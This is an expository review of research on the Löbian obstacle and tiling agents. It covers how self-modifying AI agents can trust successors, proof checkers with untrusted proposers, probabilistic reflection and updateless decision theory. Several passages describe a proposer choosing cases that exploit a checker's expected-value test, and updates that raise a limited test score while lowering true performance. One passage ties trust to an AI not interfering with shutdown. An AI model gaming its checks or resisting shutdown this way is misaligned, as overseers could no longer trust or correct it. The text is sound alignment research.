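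A version of the liar paradox shows why the step back must be dropped. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. This means that L is assertible. If we could infer L from "L is assertible", L would also be true, which is a contradiction. Without the step back, the argument shows only that L is false.

A further axiom says that the theory's other axioms are assertible. The theory can then prove, by induction on the lines of a proof, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the theory can't infer from it that it *is* consistent.

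The *box rule* lets the machine act on "A is assertible" whenever A itself would license the action. (Weaver writes "assertible" as a box, the symbol that stood for "provable" in the proof of Löb's theorem.) When the assistant proves A, the machine concludes that A is assertible and acts. If the machine can show that each instance of a claim is provable, it concludes that the general claim is assertible and acts on it. Freer's example also works, because both halves imply that A is assertible.

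How safe this is depends on the base theory. Weaver proves that if the base theory is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible. A base theory that is merely consistent isn't enough. For example, PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but the theory built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, so the box rule would license anything. Even with a sound base, the machine is allowed to act on A without coming to believe A, which is less than the paper's idea of naturalistic trust requires.

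### Delegation with descending constants

The box rule covers an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that acts for itself is a harder case, because the parent has to approve all its future judgments at once. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to keep the second agent from acting. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing some of its own code.

For successors that do act, he uses an endless series of constants, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each exactly one more than the next. The first agent may act if it proves that the action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, meaning "it is assertible that it is assertible that…" with κ₁ repetitions. Its successor needs κ₂ repetitions. The first agent knows that its successor acts only on a proof, and the step from "provable" to "assertible" adds one repetition. The total is κ₂ + 1, which equals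 κ₁, so the first agent may build the successor. All the agents use the same theory and differ only in their rules for acting.

Ordinary whole numbers can't fit the whole series, because they can't decrease forever. But any single proof uses only finitely many of the constants, and a large enough κ₁ leaves room for those, so the series introduces no contradiction. Logicians call numbers that do fit the whole series nonstandard, and Weaver describes his solution in the same way. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He thinks the paper's two repairs also have "a nonstandard flavor", and that this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem.

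This part of his response is less secure than the box rule. He assumes that his theorems about assertibility carry over to the theory with the extra constants, and the agents' rules for acting don't obey the box rule. The parent also has to prove that its successor will act in some way. But building another agent counts as acting, so the argument seems to allow an endless line of agents that each build the next, with none of them achieving the goal.

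*Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein's comments on Weaver's idea of trust, contains a parable about this kind of regress. A mathematician says he has proved a theorem, but his proof relies on his advisor having proved it. Her proof relied on her own advisor's, and so on without end, so nobody supplied an argument for the theorem. This can't happen in a sound system like PA, because each advisor would have to use a weaker system than the student, and that sequence has to stop. Löb's theorem rules out the circle of citations.

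### An agent inside its environment

Fallenstein and Soares restate the obstacle for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, an idea they take from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. Their agent makes one observation and chooses one action, which determines both its outward behavior and the program it will run afterwards. The model also includes a probability that the boundary between agent and world breaks down, in which case the new program no longer determines what happens next.

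The agent follows its fallback policy, such as "do nothing", unless it has a proof that another action is at least as good. Alternative actions and their proofs come from a "suggester", an intelligent but not fully trusted component, so the agent checks each proof before acting on it.

To justify becoming a new agent of the same design, the old agent has to prove that the new fallback is at least as good as the old one, and that the new agent will do at least as well as its own fallback. The first proof depends on how the world works. The second requires the old agent to believe what the new one proves, and both naive designs fail at this step. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't trust those proofs enough to justify even an obviously safe rewrite, and full trust in its own theory leads to inconsistency and procrastination.

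Their partial solution uses the sequence of sound theories from Fallenstein's note, not the κ construction. The κ construction reappeared under the name "model polymorphism" in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a later paper on software for checking proofs. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, published material on MIRI's research in which a reviewer of that paper declined to count the idea as one of the paper's contributions.

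Fallenstein and Soares also tried to extend their method to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. Because of the Löbian obstacle, a Gödel machine can't prove that a successor using its own theory is safe. It also can't prove that any rewrite would do strictly better than its fallback, which is to remain a Gödel machine, because it can't prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine would accept a proof of anything, and its suggester might happen to propose the best possible policy, which no rewrite could beat.

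## What the proofs leave out: added goals, new information and probability

Both repairs concern whether a parent can believe what its successor proves. Even a parent that believes every such proof tests its successors only weakly, because it requires only that the result be G or ∅. *Tiling Agents* also discusses what this test permits, and what changes when agents have sensors or act on probabilities.

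### Goals that accumulate

Suppose the successor in the register puzzle acts only if it can prove that its action achieves G and also meets some further condition B, such as "the first register holds an odd number". The right numbers, 2 and 6, are both even, so this successor never writes anything. The parent can still license it, because the outcome is ∅. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an added demand like B a "barnacle". A successor with a barnacle will also demand B of its own successors, so barnacles can accumulate from one successor to the next but are not lost.

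An agent that ranked the outcomes would have a reason to refuse this successor, since $0 is worse than $20. The proof-only agent doesn't rank them, so it accepts a successor that will sit idle as readily as one that will solve the puzzle.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject a hard-wired rule that every successor's code must contain the goal G and no other, because of the naturalistic principle. An agent that wants G already has a reason to build successors that want G, because other successors are less likely to bring it about. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want the goal to survive for this reason, not because a rule requires it. The rule would also be little help with a successor that expresses the same goal in a different form.

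Another option is to have separate rules for internal and external actions. The agent would need a proof of G before it acted on the world, but it could rewrite itself whenever the new code kept that requirement. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the parent can verify what the new code requires without assuming that what the new code proves is true. However, the agent no longer checks whether a rewrite does any good. The approach also needs a boundary between the agent and the world. The obstacle returns if a robot builds a second robot, or opens its own casing and moves the wires, because these are actions on the world.

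### A trusted checker and an untrusted proposer

Most of an agent's intelligence can be in its proposer, a component that suggests actions and supplies proofs but doesn't need to be trusted. A much simpler proof checker verifies each proof and blocks any action without a valid one. The licensing proof relies only on the checker, so it holds even if the proposer is stupid or far more intelligent than the parent. The "suggester" in Fallenstein and Soares's model plays the same role as the proposer.

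The 2013 paper remarks that machines need human help to prove things about large systems. But language models can now propose changes to a system together with the proofs, as Amin (2026) describes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. Amin's software applies this approach to a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs. A program can change the rules by which it runs, but only with a machine-checked proof that everything that worked before will still give the same result. The checker accepted a rule that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, and rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. The standard for changes can itself change, but only with approval from one level up. This resembles the chain of agents from PA+3, where approval always comes from a stronger theory.

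Any such checker must reject some good proposals. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. If an agent outputs 0 where 1 would be better, the proposer can offer a replacement that runs the checker on its own code, then outputs 0 if the checker accepts and 1 if it rejects. The checker therefore either accepts a replacement that is no improvement or rejects one that is. They also show that randomness doesn't help, and neither does asking the program to find just one improvement among the proposals.

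Using a checker that requires proofs already means accepting this loss, as Steinhardt did. The Löbian obstacle causes a greater loss because it rules out every successor of the agent's own design.

### Sensors

The licensing proof assumes that the parent knows as much about the world as its successor does, but a successor with sensors will learn things the parent doesn't know. Suppose the required sum could be 7 or 8, and only the successor will see the display that shows which. The parent can treat these as two separate cases, with 3 and 4 as the right numbers if the sum is 7. In a realistic environment, though, it can't go through the possible worlds one by one and has to reason about all of them together. The soundness schema is then no longer enough, because it guarantees that what T proves is true in the actual world, while the parent needs to know that what its successor proves will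 be true in whichever world the successor finds itself.

One remedy is to use set theory to treat each possible world as a mathematical object and define when a sentence is true in it. But a parent that proves its successor's theorems true in such worlds also proves the successor's theory consistent, so each successor must again use a weaker theory than its parent.

Bill Hibbard raised a more general objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistics, because an agent has to assume arbitrary prior probabilities, including for the reliability of its own memory, to conclude anything about future observations.

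He is right that a proof is no more certain than its premises. But if all generations rely on the same doubtful assumption, they run the risk of it being false only once, so Fallenstein's case for proof still holds. That case weakens as each generation relies more on new premises from its own sensors.

### Probability

Probability undermines the split between checker and proposer. Suppose an agent accepts any action with an expected value of at least $20. Someone has tossed a fair coin, and one available action pays $50 if it landed heads and $10 if it landed tails. The expected value is $30 (the paper misprints it as $25), so the checker accepts the action. But if the proposer has seen the coin and suggests the action only on tails, the agent gets $10 every time it takes the action.

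When every action that passes the check is certain to achieve G, it doesn't matter how the proposer chooses among them. But an expected value is an average over cases, and the proposer can select the bad ones. So even if a parent knows that its successor takes only actions with an expected value of at least $20, it can't conclude that it should expect at least $20 from the successor. The successor could instead calculate the action's expected value *given that the proposer suggested it*, which is $10 here. But that requires a good model of the proposer, which the split was meant to make unnecessary.

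Agents that reason with probabilities also face self-referential sentences, such as "you assign me probability less than 30%". An agent that knows its own probabilities can't settle on one for this sentence. If it assigns less than 30%, it will see that the sentence is true and should be certain of it. If it assigns 30% or more, it will see that the sentence is false and should assign it 0%.

In June 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz described probabilistic reflection, which avoids contradiction by letting an agent know its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but never exactly. The agent assigns the sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, and equally certain of any narrower range around 30%, but it remains unsure whether the probability is below 30%. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had no proof that agents of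 this kind would tile.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) also avoids Löb's theorem by giving up some self-knowledge. In the standard logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. The second principle, called positive introspection, corresponds to the third fact in the proof of Löb's theorem, with "knows" in place of "proves". Once the logic includes self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and the agent knows everything, including that 0 = 1. The standard logic of belief fails in a similar way.

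Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. In one, an agent can't believe something while believing that it doesn't know it, and in the other, it can't believe something while *knowing* that it doesn't know it. Löb's theorem no longer follows in either. But both logics keep the principle that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. These are enough to derive a simpler contradiction, the knower paradox, using a sentence N defined as "the agent doesn't know N".

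1. If the agent knew N, N would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know N.
2. That is what N means, so N is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows N, which contradicts step 1.

So Ahrenbach's logics are safe only if agents can't form sentences like N. Ahrenbach criticized the standard logics for needing this kind of restriction. Dropping positive introspection also wouldn't help the agents in the 2013 paper, because positive introspection holds automatically for provability in any theory like PA.

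### From proof to expected utility

In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report, Fallenstein and Soares argued that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't respect the Vingean principle. In that model, an agent has already worked out every consequence of what it knows, so if it knows that its successor will choose the best action, it also knows which action that is. People reason about clever machines more abstractly. Fallenstein and Soares gave the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who didn't know what moves it would make against Garry Kasparov but knew how it searched and could conclude that it was trying to win. They considered proof the best formal model of such abstract reasoning then available.

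By 2019, researchers were using the name "tiling agents problem" for the general question of how an agent can trust its future selves to help with its goals. Results by then covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that settle for any acceptable outcome.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to expected utility, starting from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define trust relative to a particular set of possible modifications. One agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. This requires less than the 2013 paper did, because the parent doesn't have to prove that its successor is safe, only to expect no gain from changing it.

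This definition of trust applies beyond self-modification. Humans can trust an AI if they would have no cause to wish it were built differently. If the AI also trusts humans, it has no wish to interfere when they decide to shut it down.

Many familiar decision theories don't tile. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10. On tails it pays you $100, but only if you would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After you see heads, paying just loses you $10. An agent that decides only by what it knows at that point will refuse, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

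Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this motive. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation, so it pays. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each possible situation separately, while UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy covering all of them in one calculation.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that a policy's value depends on the agent's outward behavior, not on how the agent produces it. Without some assumption like this, an agent could be penalized just for staying the same. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it and so has the same value. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent decides everything at once and so never has to trust a later decision that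 it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 leaves decisions for later, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, red is the better choice now, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent that foresaw this would want to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

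One of their theorems for UDT 1.0 rules out such traps by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good. Tiling then follows almost immediately. But the agent trusts itself only because of what Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good."

Their main theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. Suppose an agent could rewire itself in the morning so that it will take the coast road in the evening. The argument that it gains nothing by this runs as follows:

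1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then taking the coast road anyway. (This assumption is called *fine-grained fairness*.)
2. That is worth no more than the best possible combination of a morning action and an evening action.
3. The agent expects to do at least that well if it leaves the evening action to a procedure that picks the best combination, even though it doesn't yet know what the procedure will pick. (*Faith in joint argmax*.)
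4. The agent is certain that UDT 1.0, choosing the evening action on its own, would pick the same one. (*Action coordination*.)
5. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 in the evening. (*Knowledge of decision procedure*.)
6. So some morning action without any rewiring is at least as good.

A fifth assumption, *limited self-modification*, allows each modification to change only one response, and the new response can't involve further self-modification. The agent doesn't need to know which action it will take, so the theorem respects the Vingean principle, at least formally.

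Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge weak points. They describe the limits on self-modification as severe but expect that later work can loosen them considerably. They think some limits will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The proof also has the agent calculate expectations about its own expectations. Probabilistic reflection could make sense of this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out.

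Step 3 is the most doubtful. The agent must know or overestimate the value of its later choice before it knows what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit it comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

The theorems also show only that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to modify itself, so it may be indifferent. It would refuse a barnacle that it expected to hinder its goals, but the theorems don't rule out its adding one that it expected wouldn't hinder them.

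Demski and colleagues want a theory of agents that are uncertain about the results of calculations they haven't finished. They start from logical induction, a 2016 method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. Logical induction fits badly with updateless decision theory (UDT), because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. The researchers want the agent to use what it has learned since, unless it has a good reason not to.

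A variation on Omega's game shows the difference. Omega uses a biased coin and lets you watch some practice tosses first. If Omega bases its $100 decision on what you would do after seeing those particular tosses, you should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega considers what you would do after every possible set of practice tosses, you should ignore them and pay. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs would let UDT 1.0 handle unfinished calculations this way. They expect the resulting theorems to be "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

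### How much the obstacle matters

When Demski was looking for collaborators in late 2024, a commenter asked whether working on the Löbian obstacle was worth the extra difficulty. The commenter said that an AI could become very powerful while some top level of its learning algorithm stayed fixed, as in current deep learning, and that it might be easier to prove things about such an AI. Demski replied that if we don't know what algorithm a system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

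But he also said he had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. Results based on probability seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions seemed less suspicious. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove that each of its actions is safe.

He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called FairBot, which plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, a proof that they both cooperate would make them both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so they cooperate.

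Demski hopes to replace Löb's theorem here with a lemma by James Payor: if T proves □(□S → S) → S, then T proves S. To prove the lemma, note that S trivially implies □S → S, so □S implies □(□S → S), which by the premise implies S. T therefore proves □S → S, and so also □(□S → S), from which the premise gives S. Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor the third fact about provability.

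Some recent work on self-improving language models avoids the obstacle by setting a weaker requirement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited horizon. Moser and colleagues show that limits of this kind can restore firm guarantees. If a program has a fixed budget for testing and a finite list of proposals, it can test them all and find an improvement whenever there is one, as measured by the limited test. But they also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the score on the limited test and lowers the true score.
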